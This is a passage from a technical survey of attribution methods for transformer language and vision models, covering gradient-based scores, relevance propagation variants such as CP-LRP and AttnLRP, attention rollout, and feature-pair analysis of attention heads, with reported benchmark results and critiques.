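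Recomputing the softmax doesn't help with self-repair, because blocking either position alone really does change the output by only 0.01. Edin and colleagues instead try to estimate the joint effect of blocking both. Their method, GIM, recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 during the backward pass, which flattens the weights. In the example they become (0.47, 0.47, 0.07), and the formula gives about 0.03 instead of 0.005. GIM also treats the divisor in the normalization as a constant. Finally, it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, which corrects the double counting in the $x_1 x_2$ example.

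GIM scored well on a benchmark for finding which connections inside a model matter for a task. On a measure of how much of the model's performance the top connections recover, it averaged 2.13 across 11 model-task combinations, compared with 1.56 for the best version based on integrated gradients and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. On a second measure, which ignores the sign of the scores, it scored about the same as integrated gradients.

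Edin and colleagues also scored input tokens, and measured how far the model's confidence fell when they removed the highest-scoring ones. The results for LLaMA-3.1 8B are typical:

| | BoolQ | FEVER | HateXplain | Film reviews | SciFact | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
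| AttnLRP | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GIM | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The softmax correction explains little of this gain. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three changes in turn on five models and six datasets. The average score across all 30 combinations was 0.67 for the full method, 0.66 without the softmax change, 0.55 without the constant divisor and 0.36 without the halving. AttnLRP, which also halves the credit at products, comes close to GIM without any special treatment of self-repair. This makes sense if the value path already carries most of the credit for tokens. Edin and colleagues ran this comparison only on token scores, so the softmax change may matter more for internal connections.

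The joint effect is the right one to measure if a change to the input would alter both redundant positions, but if it would alter only one, the small individual effect is correct. GIM always assumes that both would change, which Edin and colleagues call naive.

### Explaining a whole prediction with Jacobian Scopes

Most gradient methods explain one logit, but a language model often has several reasonable next words. Liu and colleagues' Jacobian Scopes start from a direction $v$ in the model's final hidden vector $y$ and score each token by the length of $v^{\top} J_t$, where $J_t$ is the derivative of $y$ with respect to the token's embedding. Each of the three versions needs one backward pass:

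- Semantic Scope uses the direction that determines the target word's logit, which makes it the plain gradient.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ would alter the predicted probabilities the most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. Its length controls how sharply the probabilities peak, so the score reflects influence on the model's confidence.

Fisher Scope uses the second derivative of the usual measure of how far two distributions differ. The first derivative at the real input is zero for every token, because the measure is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Second derivatives of a whole network normally take a lot of computation, but here the term that depends on the network's own curvature is zero, and the rest can be computed from the predicted probabilities and the ordinary Jacobian. Fisher Scope keeps only the most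 sensitive direction, which accounts for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average. Using 256 directions improved the results only slightly and required 256 backward passes.

Liu and colleagues tested the scopes on six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were predicting the last word of a story passage and translating German to English. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the drop in the correct word's log-probability. The best scope significantly outperformed both gradient times input and integrated gradients in 10 of the 12 settings. One setting was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on translation with the larger Gemma model.

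Comparing the best of three scopes with the best of two older methods somewhat favours the scopes. But Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both older methods in 11 settings, by about 1% to 7%, so the advantage looks real but small. It also depends on how one removes a token. Using padding tokens instead of zero vectors almost eliminated the differences on the smaller Gemma model. The comparison used the length of each token's attribution vector for the older methods too, so it provides little evidence about their signed versions.

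Scores computed without a target word predict the effect on the correct word surprisingly well. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the tokens that shift the whole distribution are usually the ones that likely words depend on. But because Fisher and Temperature Scope use no target word, they can't distinguish tokens that favoured the predicted word from tokens that counted against it. All three scopes describe only the effects of small changes, and attention sinks can inflate the scores of early tokens.

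### Adding curvature and masking

HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, combines a gradient-based score with two other kinds of evidence. The score of token $i$ is

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma K_i).$$

$M_i$ is a version of attention rollout that also accounts for the length of the transformed vectors. $S_i$ uses the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) to measure curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. $K_i$ measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the token is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 by default.

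Pramanik and colleagues motivate the curvature term with functions whose gradient is zero, but curvature wouldn't help in their own example or in the saturation example above. Both functions are flat on either side of the input, so their second derivatives are also zero. Masking does help with saturation, because it makes a large change to the input and measures the effect on the output. The masking term therefore directly measures a form of reliance that the gradient can only estimate.

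HETA scored higher than every method it was compared with on four models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, but its lead varied greatly between tests. With GPT-J 6B and a dataset of long-range word associations, it scored 10.3 on a test that perturbs tokens according to their attribution scores, while no other method exceeded 2.1. With the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60 on a standard deletion test, compared with 0.59 for the next-best method and 0.52 for integrated gradients.

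Some of the reported numbers can't be right as described. One measure subtracts the share of credit given to an irrelevant passage from the share given to the passage with the answer. The shares sum to 1, so the result can't exceed 1, but HETA's scores range from 4.25 to 5.10. The timings also look too low. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens on one graphics card. If they masked every token separately, they would have had to run a 6-billion-parameter model more than 1,100 times per second. Until someone reproduces the results, the deletion test is probably the better guide to how much HETA adds.

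The method is slow, according to the paper's own figures. Replacing the second derivatives with squared gradients cut the time from 455 to 240 seconds, but lowered the deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52. For texts of 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds per 1,000 texts. Approximating the Hessian and processing the text in overlapping windows reduced this to 580 seconds, though windows can miss links between distant parts of a text.

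### Gradients at intermediate layers

The gradient at the input doesn't show which path the influence took. In the two-layer example, $J_1 = 0.5$ and $J_2 = -2$ gave a gradient of −1.5. Swapping the two values gives −1.5 again, although the path through the first layer alone now contributes −2 instead of 0.5. The gradient with respect to the hidden vector between the layers differs between the two cases. It is $1 + J_2$, which is −1 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

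Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, apply this idea to integrated gradients by computing them at every layer, with a separate baseline for each layer's hidden vectors. They sum the entries for each position, which preserves sign and completeness. Comparing layers shows how attribution shifts between positions on the way to the output. However, the scores are for hidden vectors that already mix information from several tokens, and a shift between two positions doesn't identify which of the layer's heads caused it.

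## Relevance propagation and gradient-weighted attention

Relevance propagation also works backward from an output score, but at each operation it divides the score among the inputs by a fixed rule instead of taking a derivative. Bach and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2015 as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Gradient-weighted attention is simpler. It keeps the matrix product of attention rollout and uses gradients to make the result depend on the class being explained.

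### Dividing a score among inputs

In a linear layer, output $j$ is the sum $z_j = \sum_i x_i W_{ij}$. If the layers above have given this output a relevance of $R_j$, each input receives a share in proportion to what it supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ has the same sign as $z_j$ and prevents division by zero. Suppose inputs of 2 and 1 have weights of 3 and −2. They contribute 6 and −2, so the output is 4. If that output has a relevance of 8, the inputs get relevances of 12 and −4.

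The two shares again sum to 8. This property is called conservation, and if every layer has it, the scores of the input tokens add up to the output score. A bias also receives a share. With a bias of 1, the output would be 5, and the relevance of 8 would split into 9.6 and −3.2, plus 1.6 for the bias.

Individual relevance scores can become very large even when their total is conserved. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9 to a sum, a relevance of 1 is split into 100 and −99. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, found this problem at residual connections, where a block's output can nearly cancel its input. They rescaled the relevance of the two branches so that neither branch's total could exceed the incoming relevance.

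Relevance passes unchanged through a nonlinear function of a single number. This rule and the rule for linear layers together divide a neuron's output in proportion to its inputs, much as DecompX does. Both methods miss the effect of tokens that switch a neuron off.

### Holding attention and normalization fixed

Attention doesn't fit the linear rule, for two reasons. First, it multiplies value vectors by attention weights, both of which the model computes, and there is no obvious way to divide relevance between the factors of a product, since the product is 0 if either factor is 0. Second, the softmax that produces the weights gives each of $n$ positions a weight of $1/n$ even when all its inputs are 0, so the inputs can't account for the whole output.

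An early application to transformers, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), used relevance only to compare heads and didn't propagate it to the input tokens. To do that, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, started with gradient times input, which can be rewritten as a relevance rule. They proved that this rule breaks conservation in attention heads and, more severely, in normalization. Multiplying every entry of a vector by 1.01 hardly changes the normalized result, so the entries' scores sum to almost zero. With a variance of 1 and the usual stabilizing constant of $10^{-6}$, only a millionth of the relevance gets through.

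The method that later work calls CP-LRP treats the attention weights and the divisor in the normalization as constants. In practice, one computes gradient times input as usual but tells the software not to differentiate through these quantities, which adds no computing time. All of a head's relevance then follows the value path, so queries and keys get none.

Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They replaced every word with a placeholder, restored the words from highest to lowest score, and measured the average probability of the correct class, where higher is better.

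| | IMDb | SST-2 | Hate in tweets | Emotion in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.659 | 0.554 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.652 |
| With constant attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.675 |
| With a constant divisor | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.735 |
| With both (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.750 |

Most of the gain comes from the constant divisor. Fixing the attention weights as well adds at most 0.015, so these results are weak evidence that queries and keys can be ignored. Arras and colleagues also point out that early implementations used special rules only around attention and used ordinary gradients for the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. Two studies that report results for CP-LRP may therefore have tested somewhat different methods.

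Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in a DistilBERT classifier of film reviews. They computed the relevance of people's names to the difference between the positive and negative scores. Male and female names had similar relevance distributions overall, but the names that contributed most to a positive label were common Western male ones, such as "lee" and "barry". Those that contributed most to a negative label included "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein". This is an easy way to find names worth testing, but one would have to swap the names to learn whether the labels depend on them.

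### Propagating through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that fixed attention weights hide everything the queries and keys do. Their method gives half of a product's relevance to each factor, so the attention weights get as much as the value vectors. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax. If attention weight $a_i$ has relevance $R_i$, the score $s_i$ from which the softmax computed it gets

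$$s_i\Big(R_i - a_i \sum_k R_k\Big).$$

The remaining relevance goes to an imaginary bias, which stands for the equal weights that the softmax would produce if every score were 0. The relevance of each $s_i$ is then split equally between the query and the key.

The earlier head with three tokens shows the difference from CP-LRP. Its attention weights were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its values were 0.1, 2 and −1, and its output was 0.37. Scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 would produce these weights. If the output's relevance is also 0.37, the methods divide it as follows:

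| Token | CP-LRP: value | AttnLRP: value | AttnLRP: attention weight | AttnLRP: score before softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.035 | −0.18 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Third | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The first token's attention score gets negative relevance because attending to that token takes weight away from the second token, which contributes more to the output. CP-LRP can't capture this effect.

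However, the softmax rule makes part of the attribution depend on an offset that has no effect on the model. Adding 1 to all three scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but raises the relevance of the second score from 0.11 to 0.28. The rule also assigns 0.26 of the original 0.37 to the imaginary bias, leaving only about 0.11 to continue toward the tokens. Achtibat and colleagues count the 0.26 as conserved, but the token scores no longer add up to the output.

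There is a practical reason not to force the softmax inputs to absorb all the relevance. In an example about Mount Everest, doing so made some scores grow to around $10^{15}$, and the result looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the scores stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP gave its highest score to the number that answered the question, while CP-LRP put a lot of relevance on the start-of-text marker.

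For a broader test, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens or image patches from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order. They scored each method by the area between the two curves of the model's output, with a higher score being better. The last column shows results for a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token.

| | LLaMA 2 7B, IMDb | LLaMA 2 7B, Wikipedia | ViT-Base, ImageNet |
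|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 1.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 1.54 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | – | – | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 6.19 |

AttnLRP performs best in every column, but for different reasons. On images, it uses the γ-rule, a version of the linear rule that reduces noise by favouring positive contributions. CP-LRP nearly matches it when given the same rule, so how the methods handle the softmax hardly matters there. AttnLRP's advantage is larger on LLaMA 2.

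The largest difference was in question answering with Mixtral 8x7B, where the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer for 96% of questions with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. With Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the Mixtral gap to the model's extra components, which choose between feed-forward blocks with a softmax and multiply computed quantities inside them, so the gap may have little to do with attention. The test also assumes that the model relies only on the marked answer, which they admit isn't quite true.

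Relevance propagation needs far fewer runs than removing tokens one at a time. With a memory-saving technique, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is. It also produces a score for every neuron. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP singled out a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When the researchers switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the second neuron promotes sweets, but it doesn't confirm the first neuron's score, because the strong amplification could have produced sweets whatever the first neuron did.

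### Scores that depend on how the model is written

Halving the relevance at each multiplication also makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Computing this as (2 × 3) × 4 gives the three numbers relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12, while computing it as 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any one of the numbers to 0 would remove the whole 24.

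To see how much this matters in a network, they built a small image classifier whose attention has no softmax, so that its matrix products can be regrouped. AttnLRP's scores for two versions with identical weights and outputs had a Pearson correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave both versions the same scores. An ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't measure how large the problem is in BERT. AttnLRP's own rule for a product of $N$ factors would also assign 8 to each of the three numbers if applied to all three at once. You et al. suggest treating larger parts of the attention block as one unit but haven't tested this.

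They then compared relevance scores in BERT with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is removed. The deletion column shows the difference in results between removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant first. Higher values are better in every column.

| | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion | IMDb: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDb: deletion |
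|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On the short SST sentences, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. Switching AttnLRP to fixed attention weights one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's weaker agreement to its softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the current scores. When several scores are high and similar, that slope poorly predicts what would happen if one of the tokens were removed.

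On IMDb the two methods were nearly tied, and both did about twice as well in the deletion test as leave-one-out itself. A long review often makes the same point several times, so removing one word at a time can miss words that matter together. CP-LRP's higher correlation on SST is therefore a reason to prefer it for predicting the effect of single deletions in BERT, but it doesn't contradict AttnLRP's better results on LLaMA 2, which came from a test that removes many tokens.

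### Relevance that belongs to positions

A transformer also needs information about the order of its tokens. BERT adds a learned position vector to each embedding, while Llama models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that relevance propagation should assign relevance to this information too. If a BERT token's embedding and position vector supply equal parts of the input, a method that reports only the embedding's relevance omits half of the token's relevance.

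PA-LRP keeps AttnLRP's scores for the embeddings and adds separate scores for position. In Llama, it takes half of the relevance that reaches each rotated query and key in every layer, then adds up the positive scores for each token.

When Bakish and colleagues restored tokens in order of relevance on multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 8B's average score was 0.377 with PA-LRP and 0.365 with AttnLRP. For predicting the next word on Wikipedia, the figures were 0.562 and 0.559. Position scores alone reached 0.374 and 0.557 on the two tasks, which is surprisingly good given that they leave out the words' embeddings.

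I suspect PA-LRP's position scores contain more than position. The queries and keys in a later layer come from hidden vectors that already combine several tokens, and PA-LRP assigns their relevance to the positions of those vectors instead of tracing it back to the original tokens. The method is therefore partly a sum of local attributions from every layer. An ablation on LLaMA 2 7B fits this reading: without a separate place to collect position relevance in each layer, the score for restoring tokens on film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779.

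### Making rollout depend on the class

Rollout multiplies the same attention matrices whatever class one wants to explain. Chefer and colleagues made it class-specific by weighting each attention map before the multiplication. They computed the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to every attention weight and multiplied it by that weight's relevance. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, then replaced the relevance with the attention weight itself:

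$$\bar{A}^l = \text{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A^{l,h} \odot A^{l,h})^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^l R$$

Here $A^{l,h}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $l$, $\nabla A^{l,h}$ holds the gradients, and the plus sign means that negative results are set to 0. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each update adds the contribution of one layer. The row of $R$ for the classification token gives the score of each token or patch. The later version is easier to use because it needs only the attention weights and their gradients, not a relevance rule for every operation.

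Suppose the classification marker gives a patch showing a cat a weight of 0.6 and a patch showing a dog a weight of 0.4. The gradients for the class "cat" are 2 and −1, and those for "dog" are −1 and 2. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 1.2 and −0.4 for "cat", and −0.6 and 0.8 for "dog". Setting the negative products to zero leaves 1.2 and 0 for "cat", and 0 and 0.8 for "dog". Rollout would rank the cat patch higher for both classes.

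Setting negative values to zero gives the dog patch, which counted against "cat", the same score as an empty patch of sky. It can also give a patch credit it shouldn't get. If a patch has a product of 0.5 in one head and −0.5 in another, its average effect is 0, but the average of the positive parts is 0.25.

The scores aren't shares of the output. The gradient for an attention weight already includes the effect of all the computation between that layer and the output, but the update then multiplies it by the maps of other layers, which contain their own gradients. Doubling all the class scores would therefore double the contribution of routes through one attention layer and quadruple that of routes through two.

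### Tests on vision transformers

Vision transformers are convenient for testing these methods because one can see whether a map for "cat" covers the cat. Chefer and colleagues masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in 50,000 ImageNet pictures and measured the area under ViT-Base's accuracy curve. They repeated the test with the later version.

| | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
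|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Earlier relevance propagation | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| Gradient times relevance (2020) | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Gradient times attention (2021) | 17.32 | 54.61 |

The two gradient-weighted versions performed almost equally well, so computing relevance added little. Earlier relevance propagation ranked last when the most relevant pixels were removed first, although AttnLRP later ranked first in its own paper's ViT comparison. The choice of propagation rules evidently matters more than the general approach.

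Most of the useful information came from the layers near the output. In an ablation of the 2020 version, Chefer and colleagues used only the layer closest to the output, and the first score rose slightly, from 17.03 to 18.01. When they used only a layer close to the input, it rose to 27.33.

*GMAR* (2025) uses gradients only to give each head a single weight, based on their overall size, and then applies rollout. A head that counts strongly against the class therefore gets a large weight too. On a ViT-Large model and small ImageNet pictures, GMAR improved rollout's deletion score from 12.17 to 10.64, where lower is better. The insertion score, where higher is better, rose only from 11.97 to 12.16. Grad-CAM scored 10.09 on deletion and 10.75 on insertion, so it did better than rollout on deletion here, though it had done much worse in Chefer and colleagues' test. There are several ways to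 adapt Grad-CAM, originally a method for convolutional networks, to a transformer, which may explain part of the reversal.

In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that tracing relevance all the way to the input can make the result worse. They tested two image classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet images and a third on 2,000 bone X-rays. Methods that multiply together one matrix per layer sometimes produced scores close to zero everywhere. On ViT-Base, ALTI's maps were almost entirely zero and did worse than random scores, because ALTI set so many values to zero within each layer. DecompX doesn't multiply per-layer matrices, but its results were noisy when it started from the first layer and better when it started later.

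SkipPLUS treats the hidden vectors at a middle layer as the input and computes an attribution from there to the output. It repeats this for every later layer and adds up the results, ignoring the first half of the network. DecompX combined with SkipPLUS beat every other method by a clear margin, except in the insertion tests on the larger EVA model, where it was close to the best. Mehri and colleagues removed patches from the input entirely instead of painting over them, which makes the deletion results more convincing. The insertion results separate the methods less well, since even a random order did well.

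These scores belong to hidden vectors from the second half of the network, not to the original patches. The method still predicts the effect of deleting patches, which suggests either that these vectors depend mostly on their own patch or that tracing them through the early layers adds noise that outweighs the error it removes. Mehri and colleagues didn't test text models. A hidden vector in those models may depend on distant words, so skipping layers could easily credit the wrong words.

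## Tokens that matter by changing where the model attends

GlobEnc, DecompX and CP-LRP all hold the attention weights fixed, so they trace influence only through the value path. A token that acts through the query-key path, by changing where a head attends, gets no credit for that effect.

Suppose a head at the last position of a text attends to two earlier tokens, A and B. The last token supplies a query of 2. Token A has a key of 1 and a value of 1, while B has a key of 0 and a value of 0. Without the usual scaling, the scores before the softmax are 2 and 0, so the head's output is

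$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+1}\times 1+\frac{1}{e^2+1}\times 0\approx 0.88.$$

If we freeze the attention weights at 0.88 for token A and 0.12 for token B, A gets all the credit for the output. The last token gets none, even though changing its query to 0 would make both weights 0.5 and reduce the output to 0.5. Token B also gets none, because its value is 0, but changing its key from 0 to 2 would shift most of the attention from A to B and reduce the output to 0.12.

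Gradients include the query-key path, but they can give the wrong size for its effect. In the example, the output rises by 0.105 per unit of query, so gradient times input assigns the query 0.21, while setting the query to 0 actually lowers the output by 0.38. Integrated gradients from a query of 0 give exactly 0.38. AttnLRP also passes some relevance back through the softmax. None of these scores shows which parts of the query matched which parts of the key, which is often what one wants to know about a head.

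### Graphs that follow only the content

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) trace a prediction back through the model as a graph. They start from the final hidden vector at the last position, use ALTI's measure of closeness to score each vector added to form it, and keep only the links that score above a threshold. They then repeat this for each remaining hidden vector. For attention, the links are the transformed vectors multiplied by their attention weights, which are treated as constants. The method needs one forward pass and took 5 seconds on 50 examples. ACDC, an automated search that repeatedly replaces parts of the computation, took 8 minutes on the same examples.

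Ferrando and Voita tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had used interventions in 2023 to identify 26 heads that do this. The duplicate token and induction heads among them detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the last position, where it changes the queries of the name mover heads. The name movers then attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

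The routes consisted largely of these known heads. But an S-inhibition head enters the graph only if the vector it adds makes up enough of the hidden vector at the last position. The graph has no link for the head's main role in the task, which is to change the name movers' queries.

Anthropic's attribution graphs have the same gap at a finer scale. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build graphs whose nodes are features, which are directions in the model's hidden vectors that often correspond to recognizable concepts. To find features, they train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks with only a few features active at a time. They then replace the blocks with these features, add back whatever the second network failed to reproduce, and freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values for the prompt.

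These substitutions make the effect of one feature on another linear. With fixed weights, an attention head only multiplies hidden vectors by constant matrices and adds the results, and with a fixed divisor, normalization only rescales. The input to feature $t$, before its activation threshold, is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all routes from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and residual connections. Without the freezing, no constant $w$ could describe a query's effect. In the example with A and B, raising the query from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the output, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10 more.

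Ameisen and colleagues list the missing attention circuits as a major limitation, and say this makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the output but doesn't show why a head attended to it. The reason is presumably that "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" in the question but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945.

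A word can look unimportant in an attribution graph when it affects where the model attends. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the graph shows almost no influence from "National" on this completion. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly through the attention patterns.

More recent work still freezes attention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does so for a version of Gemma 3 that processes images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) does so for models that generate images.

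### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

One can explain a frozen attention weight in a separate step, because the score before the softmax is a simple product. Suppose the hidden vector at the attending position is a sum of parts $u_p$, and the one at the attended position is a sum of parts $w_r$. The score is then a sum over pairs:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt d}=\sum_p\sum_r \frac{u_p W_Q W_K^{\top} w_r^{\top}}{\sqrt d}$$

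*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applied this to GPT-2 small. They first traced a prediction with the attention weights fixed, then split the attention scores of the important heads into contributions from pairs of features. In a text that mentions "WebM" twice, a head attended from the second "Web" to the first "M" because a feature for "Web" matched a feature for "the previous token was 'Web'".

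Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the same step to Anthropic's graphs and recorded how much each head contributes to every link. A reader can therefore look up which heads carried a piece of information, then examine why they attended where they did. If each position has about 100 active features, a single attention score splits into 10,000 pairs of features. Making attention sparser reduces the number of scores to examine. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution.

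For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the keys of a selected 3% to 10% of heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers suspect they needed so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

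Kamath and colleagues asked the same model whether the color of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when the prompt had "red" instead. In both cases, the features leading to the answer got strong input from fairly generic features at "banana", but different attention heads carried this input. One group, which they call concordance heads, attends from "yellow" to "banana", and another group, the discordance heads, attends from "red" to "banana". The pair of yellow and banana features raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while the pair of red and banana features does the opposite. The researchers had guessed that the model recalls the color of bananas and compares it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

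The color word therefore affects the answer largely by determining which heads read from "banana". Attribution with frozen attention would give much of the credit to "banana", although that word is the same in both prompts. To test the color word's effect on these heads, Kamath and colleagues took the prompt with "yellow" and changed only the heads' queries, weakening a yellow feature and adding a red one. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". This is strong evidence for the query path in this prompt, because the intervention did not change the values at "banana". The same heads also seem to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23.

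Splitting the score doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores. In the example with A and B, raising both scores by 3 would leave the weights at 0.88 and 0.12. A pair of features that adds 3 at every position can therefore rank first without affecting where the head attends. Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the comparisons that matter.

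### What heads respond to across many texts

Explaining why a head attends to a token in one prompt may reveal only a small part of what the head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for studying heads across large collections of text. The tool shows where a head attends most strongly, groups similar queries and keys, and splits any attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

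In a poem, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query-side feature responds to an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature responds to a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as a simpler head would copy a repeated word. The rhyme affects only where the head attends, so a method that follows values would miss the rhyme.

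The words another head responds to most strongly are mainly place names. To test whether it picks out places that don't belong, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This pattern was much harder to find in ordinary text. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", for no apparent reason.

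The text was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had added Zambian features to the hidden vector at "a". The later head responded to those features. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Mixing therefore complicates keys as much as values, since a head can attend to one position because of a word that was originally at another.

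The explanation is still incomplete. With the other 51 African countries in place of Ivory Coast, the median attention to "a" was 0.27. That is well above the figure for Zambia but far below 0.87, so something more specific must have contributed. Explanations of single examples also don't establish a general rule. A different head attends between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggest it should do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but it does so strongly only up to 1986.

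*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, ICML 2026) takes a more targeted approach that doesn't need a trained set of features. A researcher chooses a property that might draw attention, such as belonging to the category the prompt asks about. The method averages the products of queries and keys, $q^\top k$ with $q$ and $k$ as row vectors, once over cases where the property matches and once over cases where it doesn't. The difference between the two matrices shows which directions in the queries and keys respond to the match.

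They applied this to Llama 3.1-8B with prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and ask, for example, which box the jam is in. An attention head can find the right box by the object's position in the list or by its identity. Position took up only two or three dimensions of the queries and keys, and identity nine or ten. Swapping both parts between the correct box's key and another box's moved most of the attention to the other box. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

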